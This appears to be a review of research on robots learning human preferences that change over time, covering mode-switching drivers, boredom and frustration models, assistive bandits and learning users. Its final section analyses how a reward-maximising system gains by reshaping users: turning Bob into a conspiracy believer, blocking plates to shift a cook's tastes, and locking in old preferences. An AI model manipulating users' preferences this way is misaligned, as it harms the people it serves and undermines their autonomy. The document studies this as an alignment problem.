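Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, assume that a person has several preference modes, such as cooperative and competitive, and that each mode has its own reward function. Within a mode, the person answers comparison queries according to the noisily rational model. A second set of weights governs the switches. It gives each mode a "mode utility", which is a weighted sum of the features of whatever the person has just experienced. The idea is that a driver who has been cut off thinks, "If I had been driving aggressively, that car wouldn't have had room." This makes the competitive mode more attractive:

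P(switch from mode i to mode j) ∝ G(i, j) × exp(utility of mode j after the last trajectory)

G is a table in which the designer sets how easily people move between modes. If all its entries are equal, any switch is possible. The designer can also rule out some switches, for example so that a defensive driver has to pass through a neutral mode before becoming aggressive. With two modes and equal entries, the formula becomes:

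P(competitive next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(competitive utility − cooperative utility)))

Suppose the competitive mode's utility is 2 points lower than the cooperative mode's after a smooth stretch of road, and 2 points higher after a cut-off. The driver is then competitive 12% of the time after a smooth stretch and 88% of the time after a cut-off. When another car tries to merge, the driver can brake or close the gap. Braking is worth 2 points more than closing the gap if the driver is cooperative, and 2 points less if the driver is competitive. Overall, the driver brakes 79% of the time after a smooth stretch and 21% of the time after a cut-off.

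A robot that asks single comparison queries has no information about what caused the driver's mood. If half of its questions follow a cut-off, the driver chooses braking 50% of the time. An indifferent driver would do the same, so the robot infers that the reward gap is zero and treats the answers as noise. Repeating the question doesn't help. Basu and colleagues cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can teach a robot only one reward function, not a mixture of several.

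They therefore chain the questions together in what they call a hierarchical query:

1. The person watches a clip of the car in traffic, which sets their mood. There is no question yet.
2. They see two ways the clip could continue and choose one.
3. They see two continuations of the one they chose, and choose again.

The robot now knows what the person watched before each answer. It can't observe their mode, so it adds up the probabilities of the answers over every possible sequence of modes, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose it is trying to tell whether the person is the driver above or an indifferent one. The person chooses to brake after watching a smooth stretch and to close the gap after watching a cut-off. The probability of these two answers is 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%, for the driver who switches modes and 25% for the indifferent one. Three such pairs of answers would take the robot from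 even odds to about 16 to 1 in favor of the driver who switches modes. If it ignored the clips, it would consider the answers equally likely from both drivers and couldn't tell them apart.

Basu and colleagues tested a version with two modes in which the entries of G were all equal, so the previous mode drops out of the formula. A driver who has been furious for ten minutes is then as likely to be cooperative after one smooth clip as a driver who was calm all along. In this version, the preference depends on the last few seconds of traffic, which is hard to distinguish from a change in the situation. Modeling a mood that lasts would require unequal entries.

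Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, ask people to rank several trajectories at once and assume that a single mode produces the whole ranking, which avoids having to model the switches between modes. In theory, rankings of six trajectories are enough to separate two reward functions. But the robot learns only how often each mode occurs. It might learn that a usually timid driver is in a hurry 30% of the time, but not that this happens after another car cuts the driver off.

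### Ten people and two nearly identical reward functions

Basu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated drivers, five at a time. The reward functions had five features, including speed and distance to other cars, and the robot chose its questions from 10,000 randomly generated chains. When the drivers never made mistakes, the robot learned one of the two reward functions faster by choosing its questions actively than by asking at random. When the drivers made random errors, the robot still learned both reward functions, though the test ran for 2,000 chained queries. The robot learned a mode's reward function faster if the driver was in that mode more often. It was slowest to learn the weights that govern switching between modes, which it needs to predict a change.

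The researchers then recruited ten people and used 50 chained queries to form a general estimate, which they refined for each participant. To test the result, they showed each person an opening clip followed by five continuations. Two were the best continuations under the two learned reward functions, two came from distorted versions of these functions, and one came from mostly random weights. Participants rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" from 1 to 7. They rated the continuations from the learned reward functions highest, and the difference was statistically significant.

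However, each person's two reward functions were almost the same, with average rewards that differed by 6% to 12%. Participants sometimes preferred one function's continuation and sometimes the other's, but their ratings did not depend significantly on their mode.

Very different preferences can produce similar average rewards. For example, weights of 5 and 1 give the same average reward as weights of 1 and 5 if both features average 0.5. That probably didn't happen here, because the researchers also found that the weight vectors pointed in similar directions.

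Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. Only a tiny part of the range of possible reward functions produces legal driving, so the robot used most of its questions to find that part and would have needed many more to separate two modes within it. The simulator may also have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry. The robot's rule for choosing questions, which favoured those whose answers it could not predict, may have contributed too. Bıyık later showed that this rule gives the best possible score to a question with two identical trajectories, which teaches the robot nothing. A random set of 10,000 chains probably contains no identical pairs, but the rule can still favour pairs that people find hard to tell apart.

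The study therefore doesn't show whether people have separate driving modes, or whether the method would find them if they did. It also doesn't test the paper's central claim, that reward dynamics match people's preferences better than a fixed reward function. Neither the study nor the simulations included a robot that learned a fixed reward function from the same people. Such a robot might well have beaten the distorted versions too.

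### Frustration that builds up and fades

Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, model a mood that lasts longer. A robot that learns by asking questions annoys people, and so does one that makes mistakes. Their model keeps a running total of these annoyances:

recent annoyance = sum over past events of [cost of the event × β^(time since the event)]

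The constant β makes past annoyance fade, much as a forgetting factor makes old evidence fade. The model converts the total annoyance into frustration differently depending on how willing the user is. If someone has just had five interruptions with a cost of 1 each, their frustration is 3.1 if they are the most willing kind of user and 7.6 if they are the least willing. For willing users, each further interruption adds less frustration than the one before, while for unwilling users it adds more. The robot uses these predictions to decide whether to ask, suggest or act.

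In a study with 17 usable participants, a humanoid robot handed people foam burger ingredients. People reported less frustration with the robot when it used this model than when it used either of two others (p = 0.041). They also finished 9% faster, with 21% fewer spoken exchanges. But frustration was the only one of five questionnaire measures that differed significantly, and its p-value would not pass a threshold corrected for five tests. Gucsi and colleagues don't report whether the predicted frustration matched what people felt, so a robot that just asked fewer questions might have done as well. In their model, frustration affects how much the robot can ask, but not which burger the person wants.

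### Boredom and a taste for change

Boredom changes what a person wants next. In *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, Baraka and Veloso (2015) modelled this change for CoBot, a wheeled robot that runs errands in an office building. Each time CoBot visits someone, it plays one of several light animations, and the person rates the visit from 0 to 10. If the ratings could change in any way, finding the best sequence of animations would be computationally intractable in general. They therefore assume that every user fits one of three patterns, which Baraka (2016) describes in detail in *Effective Non-Verbal Communication for Mobile Robots using Expressive Lights*.

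The "conservative" user has one favourite animation. After n visits in a row with the favourite, the rating is:

- r_max, if n is at most T
- r_max − α × (n − T), but never less than r_min, if n is greater than T

Say r_max is 9, r_min is 5, α is 0.5 and T is 20. The user gives the favourite a 9 for 20 visits, a 7 on the 24th and a 5 from the 28th on. T varies from one run of visits to the next, between limits T_min and T_max. This user also enjoys an occasional surprise, but not too soon. If the favourite has appeared l times in a row and l is less than T_min, the rating for a surprise is:

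highest surprise rating × (1 − (T_min − l + 1) / T_min)

If T_min is 20 and the highest surprise rating is 8, a surprise after ten visits gets a rating of 3.6, and one after 20 visits gets the full 8. The rating falls exponentially if the robot keeps repeating the surprise.

The "consistent but fatigable" user has several favourites and gets bored with each in the same way, but dislikes surprises. This user wants a long run of one favourite, then of another. The "erratic" user has no favourites and wants a change with a fixed probability p at each visit, so the average run lasts 1/p visits, or 12.5 visits if p is 0.08.

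For the first two types, the robot starts by playing every animation at least ten times in random order to find the ones with the highest average ratings. It then repeats a favourite until a moving average of the ratings starts to fall, records how long that took, and switches. The conservative user gets a single surprise before the favourite returns, and the fatigable user gets a new favourite. After several runs, the robot estimates the limits of T from the mean and variance of the recorded lengths:

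limits = mean ± (√(12 × variance + 1) − 1) / 2

For example, a mean of 25 and a variance of 10 give limits of 20 and 30. For the erratic user, the robot skips the search for favourites and estimates p as 1 divided by the mean.

Baraka tested the method on simulated users with eight animations and 350 visits, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. The true limits were 20 and 30, which the robot estimated as 20.9 and 30.8 for the conservative user and 21.7 and 27.0 for the fatigable one. For the erratic user, it estimated p as 0.079, and the true value was 0.08.

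These conditions were very favourable to the robot. The simulated ratings had a random error of only about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. At one visit per working day, 350 visits would take 70 weeks, and the robot would spend the first 16 showing random animations. It also knew each user's type in advance, which Baraka suggests finding out by asking users or giving them a questionnaire. Because the robot relies on ratings, it would conclude that a user was bored if they had only started to rate more strictly. No real users took part, and Baraka leaves open whether the three patterns describe real people.

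### When ElliQ should repeat itself

ElliQ is a commercial companion robot for older people. It can suggest about 150 activities, such as games, conversations and health check-ins. If the user accepts one, ElliQ suggests another when it is over, and the session ends at the first refusal. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, give each user two numbers for each activity, a boredom threshold t and a preference q:

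P(accept) = 0 if b ≤ t, and q if b > t

In one version, b is the number of sessions since ElliQ last suggested the activity. If t is 3 and there are two sessions a day, the user always refuses a drawing session until two days have passed. In the other version, b is the number of recent sessions without the activity, so the threshold limits how often the activity can come up. The rule is crude, but it keeps the problem small. With 42 activities, a model that treated every possible history of the last 14 suggestions separately would have to handle more than 10^22 histories.

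The robot first learns t, starting with a range of 0 to 14 sessions and narrowing it by suggesting the activity after different gaps. In the simpler of two methods, it tries each gap five times. If the user refuses every time, the robot concludes that t is at least that long; otherwise, it concludes that t is shorter. Once it has narrowed the range to one session, it fixes t and uses a standard bandit algorithm to learn q, without suggesting the activity too soon.

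The only test with real users predates this method. In that test, a bandit algorithm chose activities for 34 people, within limits on repetition that the company had set for everyone. The acceptance rate rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's usual rules. Zvi and Kaminka conclude that boredom is a key factor. But no group used the algorithm without the limits, so the improvement may have come entirely from learning which activities people liked.

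They tested the learned thresholds in simulation, using the preferences of 117 real users for 42 activities. The table shows the average number of activities that users accepted per session once the robot had finished learning the thresholds, using the simpler method and the better of two bandit algorithms:

| What the threshold limits | No thresholds | Learned thresholds | Sessions needed to learn them |
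|---|---|---|---|
| Time between suggestions | 2.49 | 4.58 | 562 |
| Number of suggestions in 14 sessions | 5.22 | 7.08 | 1,009 |

The simulations used real preferences, but the researchers drew most of the thresholds at random from the whole range, except for activities that a user had always accepted or always refused. They then compared a robot that looks for thresholds with one that doesn't, on simulated users who had thresholds by design. The gain from looking for thresholds would be smaller if real people mind repetition less than these users, or mostly mind it to the same degree. A single limit for everyone, like the company's, might then do nearly as well, but the researchers did not test that in the simulations.

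Learning also takes a long time. Completing 562 sessions would take about nine months at two a day, or under seven weeks at the 12 a day that the researchers assumed in another test. For one user profile, they cut learning from 519 sessions to 299 by giving the robot a rough estimate of each threshold in advance and having it test the most popular activities first.

### If the assumed pattern is wrong

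Each model needs different information before it can start:

| Model | What the designer supplies | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Preference modes | Features, number of modes, which switches are possible | A reward function for each mode, the weights that govern switches |
| Frustration | Cost of each interruption and error, how fast annoyance fades, the user's patience and willingness | Which help the user wants at each step |
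| Three types of user | The user's type, the shape of the decline in ratings | Favourites, how long each stays enjoyable |
| Boredom thresholds | A sharp threshold, the longest gap to consider | A threshold and a preference for each activity |

Including a mode that the person doesn't have does fairly little harm. The robot learns two similar reward functions, as it did with the ten participants, and wastes some questions. Leaving out the cause of a mood is worse. If a driver is competitive because of a bad day at work, nothing in the clips predicts the mood, so the switches look random and chained queries lose their advantage over single ones.

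If CoBot confuses two of its user types, it does what the user dislikes. When it treats a fatigable user as conservative, it gives them one unwelcome surprise and then the animation they were already tired of.

ElliQ's model can confuse boredom with other reasons for refusing. Someone who accepts an activity 30% of the time, however long the gap, has a 17% chance of refusing it five times in a row, after which the robot will overestimate the threshold. Every session also ends with a refusal unless the robot runs out of suggestions. If the user refuses because they want a nap, the robot wrongly counts that as boredom with the last activity it suggested.

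Lasting changes are a problem for the boredom model too, because the robot never revisits a threshold it has fixed. If a user who liked drawing every day now wants it once a week, the robot keeps suggesting it daily, and the refusals lower its estimate of how much the user likes drawing. If the user's tolerance grows instead, the robot never detects this, because it never suggests the activity early enough. A forgetting factor could help with the first error, but to correct the second, the robot would also have to retest shorter gaps occasionally.

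## Helping people who are still learning what they want

A person's choices can also change because they are finding out what they like. Someone with a new robot arm may ask for the direct path for a week because they have never seen another, then try a detour and keep choosing it, even though their taste hasn't changed. A forgetting factor would help the robot discard the uninformed choices from the first week, but only after the person had found the detour on their own. The robot could help them find it sooner, because it controls which paths they see.

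Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, describe this situation as a bandit problem with two players. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on the rewards they have had so far.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

The robot has to infer the rewards from the person's suggestions, but it can compensate when the person explores too little or chooses erratically.

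### Why copying the person can fail

If the person already knows what they like, the robot can carry out whichever option they have suggested most often. Suppose the detour is worth 0.3 points more than the direct path, and a fully informed user suggests it 90% of the time. A bound proved by Chan and colleagues limits the robot's total regret in this example to 0.75 points, however many trips it makes. The total regret of someone who has to learn the values from experience keeps growing with the number of trips.

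A robot that copies the user's suggestions can fail badly when the user is still learning. Suppose the direct path is always worth 0.5 to the user, while the detour is worth 1 on a good trip and 0 on a bad one. The detour goes well 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 on average, but the user doesn't know this. They are a "greedy" learner, who always suggests the option with the best average so far. They try the detour first, and it goes badly. Their average for the detour is now 0, so they suggest the direct path and the robot takes it. Trips on the direct path can't change the user's opinion of the detour, so they keep suggesting the direct path. There is a 20% chance of this bad start, and from then on the pair loses an average of 0.3 points per trip.

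A purely greedy user would get stuck even without the robot. But a user who picks a path at random on 10% of trips would, if alone, try the detour again about once every 20 trips and eventually discover that it is better. A robot that copies this user's most frequent suggestion treats these experiments as mistakes and takes the direct path anyway, so the user almost always stays stuck.

The robot can fix this by experimenting on the user's behalf, less and less often. For example, it could take the detour on trips 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, which is only 99 of the first 10,000 trips. If the detours on trips 4 and 9 go well, the user's average for the detour rises to 0.67 and they start suggesting it. Within about ten more trips, it is likely to be their most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule brings the average regret per round to zero in the long run,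 as long as the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

Some people who learn badly alone are very easy to help. For example, a person who follows the rule "win-stay-lose-shift" repeats an option after a good result and switches to another at random after a bad result, so they never settle on one option. If they choose between two paths, one that goes well 80% of the time and one that goes well 50% of the time, they take the worse one on 29% of trips, no matter how much experience they have.

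However, the robot can infer every reward from their suggestions. If it takes the detour, the trip was good if the person then suggests the detour, and bad if they suggest anything else. The robot can therefore keep a complete record of the rewards and use the best available bandit algorithm. The person only needs to remember the last trip.

This works perfectly only if every result is simply good or bad, the person always follows their rule, and the robot knows what that rule is. The rule doesn't have to be a sensible way to choose. Chan and colleagues point out that a person could do just as well by suggesting option 1 after every good result and option 0 after every bad one. In a home, a thumbs-up button would give the robot the same information.

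### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people in a task with four options and 50 rounds. Each option had its own fixed chance of giving 1 point, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Always choosing the best option would earn 40 points on average, and choosing at random would earn 25. The robot was a neural network that the researchers trained by trial and error to help one type of simulated person.

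With help, the win-stay-lose-shift person had a regret of 3.5 points, when it would have been about 7.3 without help. The best strategy without help, the nearly optimal Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2.

The researchers then paired each robot with the other types of people. The table shows how many points the robot's help added or cost:

| How the person chose | Robot had the right model | Robot assumed a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumed a fully informed person |
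|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Fully informed, with some errors | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

The mostly greedy person chooses at random 10% of the time. In Thompson sampling, the person picks each option with the probability they assign to it being the best. With the upper credible limit strategy, the person favours options that might turn out to be very good, with some randomness. The small loss for the Gittins person, even with the right model, comes from imperfect training, since a robot that simply obeyed would have lost nothing.

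Treating learners as fully informed left four of the five worse off than having no help, and the mostly greedy one lost about a tenth of the points available. The exception was the learner using the upper credible limit strategy. The researchers describe that strategy as a model of how people behave in bandit problems, so the mistake may harm real people less than it harmed the other four learners.

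To help someone reliably, a robot needs to know more than that they are still learning. When each of the five learners was paired with the robots trained for the other four, the person did better in 16 of the 20 pairings than with the robot that assumed they were fully informed, but in 11 of the 20 they did worse than with no help at all. The mostly greedy learner benefited only from a robot with exactly the right model.

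Chan and colleagues also found that the robot helped most when the person's choices were informative. Across 12 strategies, regret with help was lower when the person's first five suggestions gave more information about which option was best (a correlation of −0.82). People with less random strategies were generally easier to help.

In another version, the robot moved first in each round and either chose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to begin by trying all the options so that the person could form an opinion of each, then let the person choose for a while, and finally repeat what seemed to be their favourite. A robot trained to help a fully informed person skipped the first stage. A household robot arm could similarly show a new user several paths before asking which one they prefer.

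All of these people were simulated, and their tastes never changed. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the problem to people who avoid risk as prospect theory predicts, and let the robot see the rewards. The robot corrects for the person's caution, which helps if the caution is a mistake but not if the person just hates bad outcomes.

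### Real people and slot machines

An earlier experiment suggests that people respond to help in ways these simulations leave out. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six virtual slot machines, with 30 pulls per game. In each round, the person picked a machine, saw which one a software agent recommended, and then made a final choice. Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, the agent based its advice on the rewards and could not overrule the person.

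People playing alone had an average regret of 23, and the best agent had 22. Together they did better than either alone. But agents that did well alone weren't always more helpful to people. The second-best agent had a regret of 23 alone, 1 point worse than the best, yet people did 6 points worse with it. Another agent, with a regret of 36 alone, was about as helpful as the one with 23.

People switched to the agent's recommendation only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the advice mostly influenced later choices, because people started choosing recommended machines sooner than they would have alone. They also found that some people tried many machines before settling down, while others experimented at a steady rate throughout. People tended to do best with an agent whose exploration style resembled their own, but the researchers identified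 these styles after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm this pattern. The participants were also learning which machine paid the most rather than what they enjoyed.

### What a learner reveals that an expert does not

A robot that only watches can sometimes learn more from a beginner than from an expert. In an example from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), one action usually produces an apple and another usually a banana. The robot sees what the person does and which fruit they get, and has to work out which fruit they like.

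Suppose the two actions are buttons on a machine, and each button gives the wrong fruit 40% of the time. The person gets 1 point from the fruit they like and −1 from the other, and b is 1. An expert who likes apples knows the machine's error rate, so they expect 0.2 points from the apple button and −0.2 from the banana button. They therefore press the apple button only 60% of the time. Two presses of the apple button multiply the odds that they like apples rather than bananas by only 2.2.

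A beginner's first press is random, so it gives no information about what they like. If they then expect the same button to give the same fruit again, and expect nothing either way from the untried button, they press the same button 73% of the time if they liked the fruit and 27% of the time if they didn't. The second press therefore shifts the odds that they like the fruit by a factor of 2.7. This is true even if the machine is completely random, when an expert would have no reason to prefer either button and their presses would give no information. With a perfectly reliable machine, though, two presses by the expert can shift the odds by a factor of 55.

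So learners reveal their taste by how they react to what they get, even when the reaction is a mistake. These reactions can help a robot distinguish between reward functions that would lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, as in the earlier example of points for entering and leaving the kitchen. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four such reward functions. The robot became almost certain of the right one after watching a learner, but remained as uncertain as at the start after watching an expert.

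In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, the learner revealed more than the expert when both made many random errors, and less when both were reliable. In either case, the robot needed the right model. When it treated the learner as an expert, the probability it gave the true reward function barely rose from its initial 4% after 181 demonstrations. Treating the expert as a learner was about as bad. Wrong assumptions about the details of how the learner updated their opinions usually did less harm. For one type of learner, the robot still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it could assume.

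In Chan and colleagues' bandit problem, a robot that assumed the person was fully informed had a worse estimate of the rewards after five choices by a mostly greedy learner than if it had ignored those choices. The same happened when the learner used Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit strategy.

In the grid, the earliest demonstrations did the most harm to a robot that mistook the learner for an expert. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording their demonstrations. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand that shares control with its user, average completion times fell from 306 seconds on the first trial to 251 on the second and 235 on the third. Discarding the first trial would therefore remove most of the effect of learning, at least for a skill that people pick up this quickly. But a robot with a good model of learning might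 lose useful evidence that way, because one of Giles and Chan's simulated learners revealed the most near the beginning.

A more recent theoretical paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, considers a person whose average regret shrinks toward zero. If the best option is worth at most 1 point more than the worst, a robot that assumes the person's latest choice is their favourite will have a total regret at most 1 point higher than the person's. But the robot still can't learn how much the person values the other options, since someone who always takes the detour may like every path equally.

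The robot can learn more if the person's choices gradually come to fit the noisily rational model, because it can then infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it. The early, uninformed choices matter less as the record grows. However, the robot has to know b. Its estimates are also least reliable for options the person rarely picks, and a robot that only watches can't get them to try those options. The paper leaves open what a robot could gain by acting, as the one in the assistive bandit does.

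### Speeding up learning with a real robot

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested whether a robot could model how people learn and help them learn faster. They recorded 12 people learning to steer a seven-jointed robot arm with hand gestures, then trained a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs about the arm changed after each movement. The researchers couldn't observe these beliefs directly, so they assumed that people gave commands that would have been nearly the best if their beliefs about the arm were correct. The network learned the changes in belief that made the recorded commands most likely.

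The robot used this network to plan its teaching. It tried to bring the person's beliefs closer to the truth while changing their commands as little as possible. The arm's motion was an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's.

Ten other people then steered the arm around four points on a table. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift to one side. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. People's commands were significantly closer to ideal with teaching than without it (p = 0.001). But their ratings of their own performance (p = 0.689) and of how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299) did not differ significantly between the two conditions, possibly because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The researchers judged people's commands while the robot was still adjusting them, so the result doesn't show how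 well people would steer alone afterwards.

People in this study learned the physics of the arm, not their own tastes. Tian and colleagues applied the method to preferences only in simulation. In one case, a simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and the robot steered toward an emptier one until the person changed their mind. The researchers note that such a person may have wanted a tray with room all along, in which case their underlying wish never changed. The robot also assumed that it knew best, which raises the question of whether such steering is acceptable.

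*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) also taught a skill, racing in a driving simulator, in a larger study with 50 people. The system compared how each person drove with and without automatic help, then had them practise the skill that improved most with help, on the theory that they were most ready to learn it. People who received this coaching improved more in lap time and smoothness than people who practised alone for the same amount of time. A similar approach might not work for tastes, because a teacher can compare a student's lap with an expert's, but nobody is an expert on which path a particular user will enjoy.

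### People exploring their own tastes

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) studied people who were working out what they wanted from a robot. Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose the videos, sounds and head movements it would use to show, for instance, that it was searching. They could browse up to 100 options at a time from a collection of thousands and try any of them on the robot.

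Dennler and colleagues used this browsing to learn which features people care about, whereas most methods would ignore it or treat each click as a sign that the person prefers that option. They trained a neural network to describe each option with a few numbers, so that two options the same person had tried would get more similar numbers than one they had tried and one they had skipped. If people who try one chirping sound tend to try others and skip the spoken ones, the network learns that the difference between chirps and speech matters.

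The researchers then asked 42 other people to rank signals. The robot inferred their preferences better, and from fewer answers, when it used features learned from browsing rather than from the signals alone. So exploratory choices are useful even before people have settled on a favourite. But the study did not track how each person's preferences developed, and the robot did not choose what people explored, whereas in the assistive bandit it would.

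Research outside robotics has produced an assistant that does more to guide exploration. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to help people who have only a vague idea of what they want to write. For example, someone who wants a poem about an animal may be unable to say what kind, but realise after reading a draft about a dog that they want a pet in it. The models learned from simulated users who behaved this way. Offering these users concrete options worked better than asking open questions, but that is partly because they could not answer open questions about wishes they hadn't yet discovered.

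The researchers then had 75 people each write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the specially trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model and the original differed by only one person. Users of the trained model were also more satisfied with the finished text, but some found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had only wanted to adjust.

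Kim and colleagues found a real reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, which fits their assumption that people gradually refine what they want. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, which left little time for second thoughts. Their model also assumes that the assistant uncovers wishes people were already disposed to have. They acknowledge that some people may instead form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them. The small number of reversals doesn't show which is more common, because a person who adopted whatever the assistant offered would have no reason to reverse either.

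## When the robot's own behaviour changes the preference

If people form some of their wishes while using a robot, the robot's behaviour helps determine which wishes they form. A robot that learns from people's reactions can then raise its score by giving people more of what they want or by changing them so that they are easier to please. An algorithm that tries different behaviours and repeats whatever earns the best reactions will use either method, even if nobody programmed it to change people.

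In the cup example, the hurried user's best path is worth 3.0 points to them, and the careful user's is worth 4.4. A robot that maximises the total over all trips can therefore gain by making the hurried user careful, for instance by almost hitting the laptop once. If that trip is worth 0, the robot starts 3.0 points behind, but it then gains 1.4 more on every later trip and is ahead from the fourth trip on.

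### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic reward decision process (in full, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process"). An ordinary decision process consists of the situations that can arise, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic version adds a set of "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. An action can then change the person as well as the world:

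P(next situation, next cognitive state | situation, cognitive state, action)

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they judge an action, such as beliefs and moods, so it can change without their preferences drifting. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that current learning methods can separate the two.

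Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he believes them at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions differently:

| Action | Natural Bob | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

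Natural Bob also doesn't want to see the theories even if he comes to believe them, while the believer wants to see them even if he stops believing.

Suppose the system scores each step by the preference Bob has at that moment. Showing him the theories costs 100 points the first time, because natural Bob is the judge, and earns 100 each time after that. Over two steps this adds up to 0, which is worse than the 20 points for doing nothing. Over three steps it adds up to 100, compared with 30. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer and keep him one. After ten steps, the totals are:

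| What the system does | Bob's preference at each step | Natural Bob's preference throughout | The believer's preference throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every time | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without the change, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence the person, because the reward lost in changing them is limited while the gain keeps growing.

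This reasoning adds up points from two versions of a person as if a point meant the same to both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contested. For a robot that learns from comparison queries, it also means that whether the robot has a reason to influence its user, and in which direction, can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If both of the believer's scores were 110 points lower, at −210 and −10, he would answer every comparison as before, because the gap would still be 200 points, but the system would then score higher by leaving Bob alone. In the example of the hurried user, if the designer rescales each user's weights to add up to 1, the best path is worth 0.75 to the hurried user and 0.73 to the careful one, so the robot now gains by making careful people hurried.

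If the system scores every step by the preference Bob had at the start, changing him brings no credit. This works if the system starts with natural Bob. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he loses interest on his own, the system will turn him back into a believer, regardless of what he now wants. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will ask for more. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A robot that learns a user's weights once and then plans with them indefinitely runs a similar risk.

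### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preference that scores each step | What it does to natural Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he has at that step | Makes him a believer | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The one he ends up with | Makes him a believer | Ignores all his earlier objections |
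| Initial reward | The one he starts with | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting preference and can still cause influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on that natural course and can still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one he has at that step, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
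| Myopic reward | The one he has now, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Plans poorly and still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to decide which preference is correct |
| ParetoUD | All of them: none may rate the policy below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

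ParetoUD, their own proposal, considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD"). Among these, it picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another (the "Pareto" part). For Bob, only doing nothing is unambiguously desirable, because natural Bob objects to every conspiracy theory.

Several objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other examples. In one that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Under the initial reward, the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the unhappy poet he becomes loses 10 points per step. The natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition. So ignoring changes in preference when scoring outcomes does not stop a system from causing them.

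The myopic reward fails on clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but makes users think less of the service later. A system that optimises only for the next step ignores that later effect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. With Bob, however, a longer horizon makes influence worthwhile for the system. A longer horizon also allows slow forms of influence that a short one rules out, so no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

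In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot cook onion soup together in a video game, and the person enjoys some jobs more than others. Each onion the person puts in a pot moves their taste halfway toward handling onions, and each soup they serve moves it halfway toward serving. Someone who starts out caring only about serving is 87.5% of the way to caring only about onions after three onions in a row. Since every soup needs three onions but only one plate, a person who likes onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises the real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions, whereas one that maximises the initial reward has a reason to stop the person from ever picking up an onion. Carroll and colleagues worked this out theoretically and did not test it with people.

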